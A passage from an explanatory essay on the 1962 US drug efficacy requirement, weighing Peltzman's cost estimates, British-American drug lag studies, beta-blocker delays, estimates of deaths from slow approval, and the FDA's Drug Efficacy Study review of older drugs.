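| Pre-law drugs | 42.6 | 49.1 | 55.9 | 63.2 | 491.0 | 397.3 |
| Post-law drugs | 9.9 | 9.7 | 9.6 | 9.4 | 82.4 | 67.3 |

The net loss is the difference between the present values, roughly $400 million for each year of the law, or $330 million if a drug's benefits last only 15 years. Peltzman added about $50 million because fewer new drugs meant less price competition, though the evidence for that was weak, since drug prices rose more slowly after 1962. He then subtracted a modest amount for waste avoided. Americans were spending about $5 billion a year on prescription drugs, so he compared the total loss to a 5% to 10% tax on those purchases. He warned readers to treat the figures as orders of magnitude.

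The surplus from the pre-law drugs grows in the table, even though their average market share did not, because their shares had become more unequal and the formula gives extra weight to the most successful drugs. If their surplus had instead shrunk by about 2% a year, as it did for the later drugs, its present value would have been about $355 million and the net loss about $270 million. A third of the larger estimate therefore comes from growth that Peltzman observed over just three years.

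Peltzman also considered that the average could have stayed steady while useless drugs lost buyers and good ones gained them. If that had been happening, and the law had since removed the useless drugs, the market shares of post-law drugs should have varied less in proportion to their size, but they varied slightly more.

### Can doctors tell that a drug doesn't work?

All of this assumes that doctors would have noticed within four years if a drug did not work. Peltzman admitted that four years was somewhat arbitrary, but a longer period would have left him with too few post-law drugs to study.

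Seidman doubts that doctors can learn much from experience without large controlled experiments. *The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, a reply to Peltzman, treats new drugs as credence goods, products whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them. On this view, only good randomized trials can show whether a drug works, and without the FDA to judge the trials, companies that ran cheap, poor ones would outcompete those that ran good ones. Without proper testing, a useless drug could keep its market share just as an excellent one would, much as chaulmoogra oil kept its reputation for years.

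Peltzman's figures imply that buyers spent between $145 million and $185 million a year on the new chemical entities introduced in a typical year before the law. Suppose that some of those drugs did nothing and doctors never noticed. The surplus from those drugs was then imaginary, and buyers wasted the money they spent on them. By a rough calculation, if such drugs accounted for about a fifth of the spending and the law kept out every one, it would have saved buyers as much as it cost them.

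That is roughly twice the waste Peltzman estimated from the American Medical Association's ratings of individual drugs, so his conclusion has some room for error. He also found that drugs with poor ratings lost about 13% of their market share each year. Doctors were evidently learning, but slowly, since at that rate a poorly rated drug still has about two-thirds of its initial share after three years. The objection makes steady sales much weaker evidence of effectiveness than Peltzman's argument requires, though it doesn't show that the law's benefits outweighed its costs.

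### Are sales a measure of medical worth?

Nelson's subcommittee objected to using sales at all and insisted on expert judgment instead. Peltzman answered that if a drug had scientific merit, "somebody ought to be buying it". Nelson then named a drug that doctors often prescribed, although most experts thought they should hardly ever use it.

Peltzman treated doctor and patient as a single consumer. In practice the doctor chooses the drug, the patient pays for it, and much of what the doctor knows comes from the manufacturer. Demand for a drug therefore reflects the beliefs of doctors, who do not bear the consequences of being wrong. One congressional aide told Seidman that approving a new drug gave doctors "another weapon". Seidman found this a peculiar defense of the 1962 law, since it is an argument for controlling how doctors prescribe.

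Peltzman tried to answer the objection by looking at buyers who should have known more than the average doctor. Many large hospitals had committees that drew up lists of approved drugs. If those committees could spot bad drugs, hospitals should have bought less of the overpraised pre-law drugs from the start, and other buyers should gradually have reached the same judgment. To test this, he compared the new drugs' share of sales in their classes.

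| | One year after introduction | Four years after introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-law drugs, hospitals | 5.6% | 11.8% |
| Pre-law drugs, other buyers | 14.0% | 13.6% |
| Post-law drugs, hospitals | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Post-law drugs, other buyers | 4.7% | 4.1% |

Peltzman concluded that hospitals had been slower than other buyers to learn about the pre-law drugs. In the first-year figures, hospitals were wary of these drugs while other buyers took them up eagerly, and the difference vanished after 1962, which looks like a success for the law. But three years later the hospitals had doubled their share of spending on the pre-law drugs, while other buyers had hardly cut back. To explain the hospitals' delay, Peltzman suggested that committees take a long time to decide, or that large institutions avoid risks because their mistakes affect many patients and attract publicity.

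This is evidence against the idea that hospital experts had recognized bad drugs, but it is weaker evidence that the drugs were good. As Peltzman acknowledged, many hospital doctors also prescribed outside hospitals, so the committees may have deferred to their doctors' habits. The four-year hospital figure for post-law drugs is also very imprecise, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

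He then examined the lists of drugs that Illinois and California would pay for under their public assistance programs. Expert committees had compiled both lists, aiming for the cheapest effective remedies. If many pre-law drugs were useless, the lists should have included a smaller proportion of them than of post-law drugs. Illinois listed 31% of the new chemical entities from 1946–62 and 27% of those from 1964–70, a difference that could easily be chance. California listed 43% of the older drugs and 29% of the newer ones, the opposite of what the law's supporters would expect.

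But the older drugs had an advantage because they had been on the market for at least nine years, and some for 25. Peltzman tried to allow for this by dropping the newest drugs and comparing only those from 1964–67 with the older ones. The Illinois result hardly changed, and the California difference fell just short of statistical significance. The lists also favored low-priced drugs and left out many drugs for uncommon conditions, so a drug's absence did not mean the committee thought it useless.

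### What the dollar figure leaves out

Peltzman's estimate of $300 million to $400 million measures how much more buyers would have been willing to pay for the missing drugs than companies would have charged for them. Some of his admirers mistook it for a count of illnesses or deaths. A profile in the libertarian magazine Reason, *Spotlight* (1976), described it as a cost "in terms of sickness and death".

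The method is particularly bad at valuing breakthroughs. The demand line that Peltzman estimated for pre-law drugs reaches zero sales at 1.87 times the average price of older drugs, which implies that no buyer would have paid even twice that price for a new one. That limit may be fair on average for a new antihistamine, but it is far too low for the first effective treatment of a fatal disease. If the law blocked or delayed even a few such treatments, patients lost far more than the estimate shows.

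Peltzman called his analysis inadequate for unusually beneficial or unusually harmful drugs and dealt with them in a longer study. According to Seidman, he weighed the harm from an occasional disaster like thalidomide against the harm from delaying major advances. This was speculative, because nobody knew how many disasters the law would prevent or how many advances it would delay. Peltzman thought the safest conclusion was that the law had not yet significantly improved safety or blocked any extraordinary advance. But he judged that its procedures were too cautious, and that Americans would probably be better off accepting a greater chance of disaster in return for faster progress.

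An FDA witness rejected this kind of accounting, telling Nelson's subcommittee that the agency did not know how to put a dollar value on a human life. Yet the agency assured the senators that the benefits of its system "far outweigh any risks" without having measured either. Peltzman's numbers could at least be checked. Several of his choices also lowered his estimate of the loss. He left out sales to hospitals, which bought about a quarter of manufacturers' output by value, and he assumed that buyers lost nothing when new combination drugs disappeared.

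Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins published a comment on Peltzman's article in 1975 in the *Journal of Political Economy*, where the article had appeared, and Peltzman replied. Two years later, Seidman quoted a staff economist for a federal panel reviewing drug regulation, who thought it "impossible on the available evidence to draw firm judgments" about the law's overall effect on consumers. That seems right for Peltzman's dollar figure, but the evidence that the law reduced the number of new drugs is considerably stronger.

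### Peltzman revisited

The estimate nevertheless influenced policy. The 1975 *Economic Report of the President* drew on it to argue that existing laws were imposing significant costs on the economy, and later reports also cited it. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan 2021) traces this influence to the Trump administration's efforts to speed up drug approval. The paper summarizes Peltzman's method and examines two recent cases, the approval of generic drugs and of COVID-19 vaccines, but does not re-estimate the effect of the 1962 law.

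A generic is a copy of a drug whose patent has expired. Its maker needs FDA approval but does not have to repeat the original trials of safety and effectiveness. Mulligan chose generics because doctors and patients already have years of experience with the drugs, so they need little protection from useless ones. The FDA approved 54 generic applications a month in the two years before May 2017 and 73 a month in the next two years, under a commissioner who made competition a priority. Adjusted for inflation, retail prescription prices rose 3.7% in the earlier period and fell 1.5% in the later one.

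Prices fell faster still in the following two years, by 5.1%, even though approvals slowed to 61 a month, so prices did not track approvals exactly. Mulligan notes that changes in enrollment in Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, may also affect drug prices. In Mulligan's model, easier approval of generics discourages companies from developing new drugs, because they earn less once their patents expire, but consumers gain more from competition than they lose from reduced innovation.

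These results support Peltzman's view that barriers to approval can raise prices by limiting competition, though this effect was a minor part of his estimate. They can't show whether proof of efficacy is worth its cost, because every generic copies a drug that has already passed the FDA's review. Mulligan also finds that removing obstacles to generics brings fewer new drugs, whereas Peltzman believed that removing the efficacy requirement would bring more.

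The vaccine case is closer to drug lag. The Becker Friedman Institute, summarizing Mulligan's work, puts the cost of a half-year delay in approving COVID-19 vaccines at about a trillion dollars in the United States alone. Most of Peltzman's missing drugs could not have had nearly as large an effect, because a vaccine in 2020 could help reopen an entire economy as well as save its recipients. The vaccines had also succeeded in large placebo-controlled trials. The estimate therefore shows how much it can cost to wait for a product that works, but a regulator can't use it to predict how many of the products still awaiting proof will work.

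Mulligan also identifies a cost that Peltzman's calculation omits. If a high standard of proof keeps a good drug off the market, some patients will take an unproven treatment instead. During the pandemic, many people turned to remedies outside the FDA's jurisdiction, whose sellers did not have to show that the products were safe or effective.

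## What do comparisons with Britain and Europe show about delayed drugs?

In the 1960s and 1970s, many useful drugs reached American patients years after British patients had them, and some did not arrive at all. American regulation also seems to have roughly doubled the cost of developing a new drug. Some critics estimated how many Americans the delays had killed, but these estimates are much weaker evidence because they depend on a few heart and blood pressure drugs and on generous assumptions about how soon doctors would have used them.

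### The same science under different rules

Peltzman's forecast made no allowance for research getting harder. A comparison with Britain helps check for this, because British companies drew on the same discoveries, British doctors had comparable training, and thalidomide had harmed British patients, but the rules were different. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas explain in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978) that before 1963 a British company only had to register a new drug. From 1963 a Committee on Safety of Drugs reviewed drugs before they went on sale, much as the FDA had done since 1938. Britain did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971, when the Medicines Act took effect.

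British regulators still paid some attention to efficacy in the 1960s. Wardell and Lasagna quote the committee's 1965 policy of regarding an unproven medicine as unsafe if the illness was serious and doctors already had a satisfactory treatment. Britain in those years therefore resembled the United States before 1962.

The comparison has a serious weakness because the same companies sold drugs in both countries. In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (1977), Grabowski and Vernon traced American-discovered drugs sold in Britain. Companies introduced 57 of these drugs there in 1960–62, two-thirds of them after launching in the United States. When American rules slowed launches at home, they slowed launches in Britain too, and by 1969–71 the number had fallen to 21. Companies eventually adapted by launching a larger share in Britain first. Of the 28 introduced there in 1972–74,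 18 reached the United States later or had not reached it at all. The change took years, partly because American law barred companies from exporting drugs that the FDA had not approved, so they had to manufacture them abroad.

British companies also planned many of their products with American buyers in mind. If a company abandoned a drug because the proof required in the United States cost too much, patients in both countries went without it, and comparing the two markets would show no difference. A comparison with Britain can therefore measure drug lag fairly well but misses much of drug loss.

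### Seventy-seven drugs against twenty-one

The best-known count, Wardell's *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973), covers 180 drugs introduced from 1962 to 1971 in nine areas of medicine. Wardell found that nearly four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States. Fourteen reached both countries in the same year. His book with Lasagna gives the remaining figures.

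| New drugs, 1962–71 | Britain ahead | United States ahead |
|---|---|---|
| On sale in both countries by the end of 1971, but earlier in one | 43 drugs, by 2.8 years on average | 25 drugs, by 2.4 years on average |
| On sale in only one country at the end of 1971 | 77 drugs | 21 drugs |

Among the 82 drugs that reached both countries, the American leads cancel out about half of the British ones, leaving a net British lead of only nine months per drug. That average excludes the 77 drugs that Americans still lacked, which make up most of the difference. Time's *The Drug Lag*, reporting the study, wrongly described those 77 drugs as missing at the beginning of the decade, which would make them a backlog from before the 1962 law.

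Britain's lead was clearest in heart, lung and digestive drugs, diuretics, and antibacterial drugs. In cancer treatment, the two countries had about the same number of exclusive drugs, and none stood out as especially good or bad. The United States also compared badly with the rest of the world. It was the fifty-first country to get rifampin, one of the least toxic of the highly effective tuberculosis drugs.

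A drug could be missing from the American market even though the FDA had never refused it. Roche, for example, had never applied for US approval of nitrazepam, a sleeping pill with a very low risk of fatal overdose. Wardell and Lasagna tried to find out how much regulation had influenced Roche's decision, but they could not.

Some of the delay came from an FDA policy that was not written into the law. Until 1975 the agency relied almost exclusively on American trials as evidence of efficacy, so a company with convincing results from British trials had to repeat the trials on American patients. Carbenoxolone, a drug for stomach ulcers, shows how little foreign experience counted. The head of the FDA's Bureau of Drugs said that experts judged it unfit for the American market. At the time, there were nearly 400 publications about the drug, but American researchers had tried it in fewer than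 twenty patients.

### What doctors thought the drugs were worth

A drug available only in Britain matters little if British doctors don't use it. In the spring of 1972 Wardell sent questionnaires to specialists at twenty British teaching hospitals, asking how often they used certain drugs and what would happen to their patients without them. He did not tell them that Americans lacked some of these drugs.

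The asthma specialists used salbutamol far more than anything else. They predicted that if they lost both salbutamol and a related drug, only a third of the patients taking them would be unaffected, and 19% would have a worse outlook. For angina, chest pain caused by a poor blood supply to the heart, specialists expected two-thirds of patients on beta-blockers to have worse pain control without them. Co-trimoxazole, an antibacterial drug, seemed easier to replace. It was the specialists' first choice for a severe kidney infection, but they thought somewhat more than half the patients would do just as well on something else.

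These are opinions, and some went beyond the evidence. The specialists estimated that a fifth of the ulcer patients who took carbenoxolone avoided surgery because of it, although no trial had clearly shown that the drug reduced the need for surgery. Many who answered about angina pointed out that nobody knew whether any of the drugs changed a patient's prognosis. The specialists' answers about how often they used each drug are more reliable, and they show that British and American specialists were treating several common diseases differently.

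Wardell also asked the 216 physicians in his own university's department of medicine about twelve drugs that Americans could not get. The average respondent had heard of 1.6 of them. Only six of the 45 specialists who might have prescribed salbutamol recognized the name. This helps explain why American doctors did not complain more about the lag. Those who did know about a drug usually wanted it. All nineteen respondents who knew the properties of the heart drug practolol wanted to have it. About three years later, British doctors discovered that it could damage the eyes and the gut.

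### Did Britain pay for its lead in side effects?

Wardell (1974), in *Therapeutic implications of the drug lag*, concluded that Britain suffered more harm from new drugs than the United States, but not much more, because it had more of them. He judged this extra harm a very small part of the harm that all drugs do, and smaller still after subtracting the side effects of the older drugs that patients would otherwise have taken.

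Part of his evidence came from New Zealand, where companies introduced drugs in much the same pattern as in Britain and doctors reported side effects more often than anywhere else. In the four years to March 1972, they reported 93 deaths of patients with suspected drug reactions. About a quarter of those patients had taken a new drug, but most of them had also taken an older one that could cause the same reaction. A new drug was the only likely cause in 6.5% of the deaths. This percentage does not show that a new drug is safer to take than an old one, because old drugs naturally cause most deaths when they make up most prescriptions.

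British asthma deaths also rose sharply in the 1960s, especially among the young, and researchers linked the rise to the overuse of inhalers. Wardell and Lasagna argue that drug approval was not to blame, since the medicines were mostly old and no trial before sale could have revealed how patients would overuse them. They recommend better monitoring after approval, which was already far more thorough in Britain than in the United States.

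Reports of side effects are slow to reveal reactions that take months or years to develop. Practolol went on sale in Britain in 1970, but doctors did not recognize its worst effects until 1974, the year Wardell published his verdict.

### The gap narrowed, then stayed open

*The drug lag revisited* (Wardell, 1978) repeated the count for 1972–76. Of the 82 new drugs in those years, 71% were on sale in only one of the two countries, and Britain had 2.6 times as many of these as the United States. The biggest medical differences had shrunk. Americans had caught up in antibacterial drugs by 1974 and now had better treatments for asthma. Wardell credited more realistic regulation and better trials in the United States, greater caution in Britain, foreign companies' growing skill at entering the American market, and publicity about the earlier studies. He could not say how much each had contributed.

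*The drug lag* (1989), by Kenneth Kaitin and colleagues, extended the comparison to 1977–87. Companies introduced 114 drugs first in Britain and 41 first in the United States. Britain had 70 drugs that the United States lacked, and the United States had 54 that Britain lacked, so the difference in availability had nearly disappeared. But among drugs that reached both countries, those introduced first in Britain took an average of 60.7 months to reach the United States, while those introduced first in the United States took 28.9 months to reach Britain. These delays may be long partly because some old drugs finally reached the second country in this period. The overall lag was 1.9 years in both 1978–82 and 1983–87.

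| Type of drug | British lead in years, 1977–87 |
|---|---|
| Respiratory | 5.1 |
| Cardiovascular | 3.2 |
| Central nervous system | 3.2 |
| Anticancer | 2.9 |
| Anesthetic and analgesic | 2.0 |
| Gastrointestinal | 2.0 |
| Endocrine | 1.4 |
| Anti-infective | 0.8 |

If the burden of proof caused the lag, the delays should be longest for drugs whose effectiveness is hardest to prove. Grabowski and colleagues had suggested this, saying it is presumably much easier to prove that an antibiotic works than that a heart drug does. Most categories in the table fit this pattern, but respiratory drugs had the longest lag of all, even though a doctor can measure within minutes whether an inhaler has opened a patient's airways.

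Comparisons with the whole world make the lag look longer. According to Econlib, researchers at Tufts University found that 72% of the 46 drugs approved in the United States in 1985 and 1986 had already been available abroad for an average of 5.5 years. Almost any country will show a lag when compared with the fastest of many, so the British figures are the fairer test.

### Had the easy discoveries run out?

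The FDA attributed the fall in new drugs to researchers having already made the easier discoveries. An earlier study by the economist Martin Baily had found signs that both regulation and exhausted research opportunities were to blame. When Grabowski and colleagues added five more years of data to Baily's equation, his measure of exhausted opportunities was no longer statistically significant. They needed another way to separate the two explanations, so they compared the United States with Britain.

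They measured research productivity as the number of new chemical entities that a country's own laboratories discovered and introduced there per million inflation-adjusted dollars of research. They assumed a gap of about five years between spending the money and selling the drug. Leaving out imported discoveries reduced the influence of American rules on the British figures.

| New drugs per $1 million of research | 1960–61 | 1962–66 | 1966–70 | 1970–74 |
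|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.232 | 0.054 | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| Britain | 0.408 | 0.232 | 0.144 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If everything except American regulation, including harder science, more elaborate safety tests and fear of another thalidomide, cut productivity threefold in both countries, then American regulation accounts for the remaining factor of two.

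Their statistical version works in the same way. They estimated that British productivity fell by about 15% a year in the 1960s and assumed that American productivity would have fallen at that rate anyway. They then fitted this equation to American data for 1954–74:

log(new drugs ÷ research spending) = −0.49 − 0.10 × (years up to 1960) − 0.15 × (years after 1960) − 0.85 × (1 from 1962 onward, 0 before).

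The last term is the effect they attributed to the law. A drop of 0.85 in the natural logarithm means that each new drug required about 2.3 times as much research. When they replaced the sudden change in 1962 with the FDA's average approval time, which rose from 7 months to 27, the multiple was just under 1.9. Across all versions of the model, it was between 1.8 and 2.3.

The economists deliberately chose assumptions that would lower their estimate of the law's effect. They treated the whole British decline as unrelated to regulation, although Britain had tightened its own rules in 1963 and American rules affected British companies. When they instead estimated the trend after 1960 from the American data, the decline from other causes was only about 9% a year, which would have meant attributing more of the American decline to the law.

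Two features of the method, however, weaken the estimate. The British figures include only two years from before 1962, and British laboratories produced few drugs in any one year. The equation also dates the law's effect from January 1962, although Kennedy did not sign the law until October, so the estimate may include part of the slump that came before it. A doubling of costs is still the best available estimate, and it contradicts both Peltzman's conclusion that the law caused the entire fall in new drugs and the FDA's suggestion that science was the main reason.

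Britain's own efficacy requirement provides a second, weaker test. From 1966–70 to 1970–74, British productivity fell by more than half, while American productivity fell by about a quarter. This is what we would expect if requiring proof makes new drugs more expensive, but the British law had been in force for only three years.

### Beta-blockers, drug by drug

Beta-blockers reduce the effect of adrenaline on the heart, so it beats more slowly and needs less oxygen. Critics of the FDA cite them more than any other drugs, but the dates they give rarely agree. Propranolol, one of the first beta-blockers, went on sale in the United States in 1968, but StatPearls (2020), a medical reference work, says it has been there since 1973, which is when the FDA approved it for angina. "Approved" can refer to a drug's first sale or to a particular use.

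| Drug and use | Britain or Sweden | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Propranolol, first sale | Britain, 1965 | 1968, mainly for certain disorders of heart rhythm |
| Propranolol for angina | In wide use in Britain by 1972 | 1973 |
| Propranolol for high blood pressure | In use in Britain by 1972 | Still not approved in 1975 |
| Practolol | Britain, 1970; severely restricted by 1976 | Never approved |
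| Oxprenolol | On sale in Britain by 1971 | Early 1980s, for high blood pressure |
| Timolol | Britain, 1974 | 1981, to prevent second heart attacks |
| Alprenolol after a heart attack | Sweden, about 1976 | Not approved by 1979 |

Even Wardell gives two dates for propranolol's approval for angina. His book with Lasagna puts it in 1973, while *More Regulation or Better Therapies?* (1979) puts it in 1974 and calls it at least six years overdue. By then the FDA had thirteen published studies that it considered well controlled. Even so, a House subcommittee heard from a consultant who found fault with all thirteen, and it accused the agency of breaking the law by approving the drug. Since the proof existed, the requirement for proof had not held propranolol back for angina. But the FDA could expect this kind of accusation, so it had good reason to wait for more evidence.

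American doctors could legally prescribe propranolol for angina from 1968, and the American Medical Association's drug guide described this use in 1971, so some patients benefited before the FDA approved it for angina. Others probably did not, because the manufacturer could not supply instructions for an unapproved use and doctors who prescribed it would have been in a weaker position if a patient sued.

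The newer beta-blockers were delayed for two other reasons, neither of which followed directly from the rule that a drug must work. For a time, large American trials of every beta-blocker except propranolol stopped because the drugs were suspected of causing tumors in one strain of mouse. That was a question of safety, which the FDA could have raised under the 1938 law. Later, in 1977, the agency proposed requiring two American trials of a beta-blocker even when foreign studies were adequate.

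Some of these delays did patients little harm. When the FDA finally approved oxprenolol, it rated the drug as offering "little or no therapeutic gain", according to Citeline's *Ciba-Geigy's Second Beta-Blocker Is Trasicor (Oxprenolol)*. Metoprolol, a similar drug, had been on sale in the United States since 1978.

### Practolol and both kinds of error

In his 1979 article, Wardell estimated that practolol would save at least 10,000 American lives a year if doctors made the best use of it in heart attack patients. He did not show a calculation. The most likely basis is a large international trial of 3,038 people recovering from heart attacks, reported in *Improvement in prognosis of myocardial infarction by long-term beta-adrenoreceptor blockade using practolol* (1975). The number is not absurd, since the FDA later estimated that timolol could save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year if used in the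 same way.

The researchers had planned to enroll 4,000 patients but stopped early because practolol was injuring people. Some patients developed rashes and eye damage. In others, thick scar tissue formed around the gut, a condition called sclerosing peritonitis that could take a long time to appear. *An instructive example of a long-latency adverse drug reaction* counts 201 reported cases. In July 1976 a health minister told Parliament that 14 patients who had received practolol had died, 12 of them with damage to the gut (Hansard, 1976). By then, hospitals could use the drug only for certain life-threatening conditions.

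Reports about practolol kept arriving after the injuries had largely stopped. According to Hansard (1978), regulators had 2,185 by November 1978, including about 1,130 mentions of eye damage, 1,256 of skin reactions and 309 of deafness. Many patients had more than one of these, and the drug did not necessarily cause every case.

Wardell knew all this and still thought the harm would be "small, controllable, and highly acceptable" to patients at risk of dying. If his estimate of 10,000 lives was right, that judgment is defensible when practolol is compared with no treatment. But other beta-blockers could also prevent heart attack deaths, and doctors did not see the same syndrome with them. Compared with timolol or alprenolol, practolol added a danger for heart attack survivors with no clear extra benefit. The British restriction also ended long-term treatment at home, the use that would have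 saved those lives.

Whether approving practolol was a mistake therefore depends on the patient and the alternatives. British approval looks like a false acceptance for someone with angina who could take propranolol, but refusing practolol might have been a false rejection for a heart attack survivor who could get no other beta-blocker. The efficacy requirement would not have protected anyone, because practolol worked. Animal tests had not predicted the injuries either, and doctors discovered them only after 250,000 patient-years of use, according to Gieringer's *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (1985).

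The United States avoided practolol because of general caution about new beta-blockers. Nobody at the FDA had foreseen that the drug would damage the eyes and gut. The same caution delayed other beta-blockers that could have prevented heart attack deaths without causing that damage.

### How to get 120,000 deaths

Gieringer, a policy consultant at Stanford, made the most explicit estimate of deaths from FDA delay, putting them at between 21,000 and 120,000 Americans per decade.

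He began with death rates from eleven causes that drugs had helped to reduce between 1950 and 1977. After consulting medical experts, he judged how much of each fall was due to drugs introduced since 1950. The total came to between 50 and 102 deaths a year per 100,000 people. Spread over 27 years, the lower figure means that new drugs cut the death rate by a further 1.85 per 100,000 every year. If every drug had arrived a year late, each year would have had the previous year's higher death rate. In a population of 200 million, that is

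1.85 × 2,000 = 3,700 extra deaths a year, or 37,000 per decade.

The higher figure gives 76,000. Without tuberculosis, whose main drugs appeared before 1950, the range is 32,000 to 65,000. Gieringer then multiplied these rates by the length of the delay, using the FDA's average approval times for important drugs. A delay of eight months at the lowest rate gives 21,000 deaths, and nineteen months at the highest gives 120,000.

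More than 70% of Gieringer's total comes from high blood pressure and stroke. Without those two, the estimate for a one-year delay would be about 8,000 to 22,000 deaths per decade. Their death rates are also a poor guide to the effect of delayed approval. In the early 1960s only about 12% of Americans with high blood pressure had it under control, although drugs had been available for years, and the figure reached 45% or more only after a national education campaign in the 1970s. Approving the drugs a year earlier would not have brought that campaign forward by a year. Gieringer acknowledged this problem, and also that most of the gains came from drugs approved before 1962, when the FDA was still quick. His total is therefore an estimate of the deaths delay would cause if later drugs were as valuable as those of the 1950s.

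He compared these deaths with the harm from disasters that strict regulation had prevented, which he put at about 5,000 to 10,000 deaths and serious injuries per decade. He got that figure by comparing the United States with other developed countries, which also reviewed drugs before sale, but the deaths from delay are measured against having no review time at all. This mismatch may not distort the result much for the 1970s, since government auditors found that four of five foreign countries approved drugs 6 to 18 months faster than the United States did. The mismatch matters more for later years, after the FDA sped up.

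Gieringer attributes 45,000 to 70,000 deaths to the delay in approving beta-blockers alone, as many as in many of his estimates for all drugs over a decade. He took the FDA's estimate that timolol would save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year and multiplied it by the seven years between 1974, when the first evidence appeared that beta-blockers prevent second heart attacks, and 1981, when the FDA approved timolol for that purpose. But the timolol trial that persuaded the FDA came out only seven months before the approval, and a delay of seven months would account for about 4,000 to 5,800 deaths. The rest of the seven years went into getting convincing proof, and that time counts as the FDA's delay only if the 1974 evidence was already good enough to act on.

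Estimates of deaths from delayed drugs also overlap. Wardell attributed 10,000 deaths a year to the lack of practolol and, in the same article, 10,000 a year to the lack of alprenolol. The estimate for timolol covers much the same patients. Any one of the three drugs could have saved them, so adding the estimates together would count the same deaths more than once. All three estimates also depend on the assumption that doctors would have immediately prescribed the drug widely, and American doctors already had propranolol.

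Smaller claims have similar weaknesses. Wardell and Lasagna estimated that at least 3,700 Americans died of accidental poisoning by sedatives and sleeping pills during the five years in which Britain had nitrazepam and the United States had no similar drug. They judged that about a third of the deaths from sleeping pills were preventable, because a third of sleeping-pill prescriptions in New Zealand were for nitrazepam. This reasoning assumes that the people who died would have been as likely as anyone else to switch to nitrazepam.

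Gieringer and Wardell, who made these estimates, had policies to promote. Gieringer published in the journal of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, and argued that the government should stop requiring approval and rely on warnings to patients instead. Wardell was an adjunct scholar of the American Enterprise Institute, which favors free markets and published his book and his 1979 article. Wardell was more moderate than many who quote him. He called the efficacy requirement "in itself reasonable" and blamed the way the FDA interpreted it. He wanted the agency to approve most drugs after the middle stage of human trials and watch them closely once they were on sale.

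### A lag that closed while the law stayed

The American lag behind Europe disappeared. After 1992, when companies began paying fees to fund faster review, American approvals sped up, and the United States now usually gets new drugs before Europe does. Congress kept the efficacy requirement throughout, including between 1972 and 1976, when Wardell recorded an early improvement.

Much of the lag must therefore have come from practices the FDA could change without giving up proof of efficacy, such as slow reviews and the refusal to rely on foreign trials. This supports Wardell's view more than Gieringer's. But it does not show that proof has become cheap, because European regulators now require evidence of efficacy too, and comparing approval dates cannot identify drugs that no company can afford to test.

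## Did the requirement screen out bad drugs more than good ones?

The requirement probably screened out bad drugs slightly more than good ones. By the American Medical Association's ratings, new drugs of doubtful efficacy almost disappeared after 1962, while the number of new effective drugs fell by about half. But those ratings cover only ten doubtful drugs, and most of the decline was in drugs that would have worked. Stronger evidence for requiring proof comes from an expert review of drugs already on sale and from large trials of treatments that doctors had good reason to trust.

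### Judging 16,500 claims

The 1962 law also covered drugs that the FDA had approved between 1938 and 1962 on safety alone. These drugs show what companies sold, and what evidence they gathered, when no law required proof of efficacy. The FDA assigned the first assessment of their efficacy to the National Academy of Sciences and its research arm, the National Research Council, which carried it out from 1966 to 1969 as the Drug Efficacy Study.

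For the Drug Efficacy Study, 180 specialists sat on thirty panels, each responsible for a type of drug (National Academies, *The Drug Efficacy Study 1966-1969*, 2013). An FDA notice gave companies 60 days to send in their labels, about five to ten key references and any unpublished data (reprinted by the National Academy of Sciences as *Federal Register Announcement of 9 July, 1966*). The panels also searched the FDA's files and the medical literature. They judged each claim separately, so a drug with six uses on its label needed six decisions. The ratings in the federal drug regulations (*Title 21*) include "effective", "probably effective", "possibly effective" and "ineffective".

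The Supreme Court reported in its 1973 *Hynson* opinion that the panels had evaluated about 16,500 claims for 4,000 drugs. The panels found that 70% of the claims lacked substantial evidence and that only 434 of the drugs were effective for every use claimed.

Whole products did better, because a drug could stay on sale if it worked for at least one of its uses. According to the FDA's *A Brief History of the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research*, by 1984 the agency had found 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 (31%) not effective. The other 167 were pending.

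Freis (1970), in *Cardiovascular Drugs*, described the evidence two of the panels saw when they reviewed about 300 heart and blood pressure products. In several categories, no well-designed controlled trials existed, and companies often relied on a few testimonials. More than 50 products contained crude extracts of *Rauwolfia* root, the source of the blood pressure drug reserpine. The panel found no good evidence that these extracts worked better or caused fewer side effects than pure reserpine. Some companies had also mixed the root with vitamins. But the evidence for digitalis, many diuretics and many blood pressure drugs was good or excellent. Without a legal requirement, companies and researchers had produced good evidence for some kinds of drugs but not others.

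### What a failing grade meant

The official term for a failure in the FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* is "lacking substantial evidence of effectiveness". The term covers drugs that had failed in good trials as well as drugs that nobody had tested properly.

Long-acting angina drugs show how hard it could be to tell good drugs from bad ones. In one careful trial that Freis describes, half the patients on a placebo reported fewer attacks over the first two to four months, and none of the long-acting drugs did better. Only about a quarter of the patients referred to the researchers were suitable for the trial. The panel could find no conclusive trial showing that these drugs worked, so it relied on other published reports and its members' own experience. Yet Congress had deliberately excluded that kind of experience as proof. The Supreme Court noted that the hearings behind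 the law had raised the concern that doctors' beliefs, "no matter how fervently held, are treacherous".

The psychiatry panel rated the sedative captodiame less than effective mainly because of one trial in 17 restless elderly patients. The panel also had two favorable reports, but those were small too. A trial with so few patients can easily miss a real benefit.

Even a rating of "probably effective" could end a drug's sales. The FDA gave companies only months to supply convincing trials, and many decided not to pay for them. The FDA eventually withdrew 33 of the 68 products that the psychiatry panel had considered. Some of the 1,051 products that failed overall probably worked, but nobody knows how many, because nobody systematically retested them. The study therefore shows how many claims lacked proof, but not the false rejection rate.

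Delay during this review kept old products on sale until the FDA reached a decision, the opposite of its effect on new drugs awaiting approval. The FDA issued its final decision on certain combinations of estrogens and androgens on May 27, 2026, nearly sixty years after the panels began work. The agency still lists five open proceedings, including one on amphetamines.

### Twelve years of Panalba

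Panalba, an antibiotic that the Upjohn Company had sold since 1957, is the best evidence that doctors could keep prescribing a bad product for years. It combined tetracycline, which works against many infections, with novobiocin. Upjohn conceded that several safer and more effective drugs treated the same infections as novobiocin. According to company figures in *FDA and Panalba* (Mintz, 1969), 23,000 doctors regularly prescribed Panalba and patients had received 750 million doses. The drug brought in 12% of Upjohn's domestic gross income.

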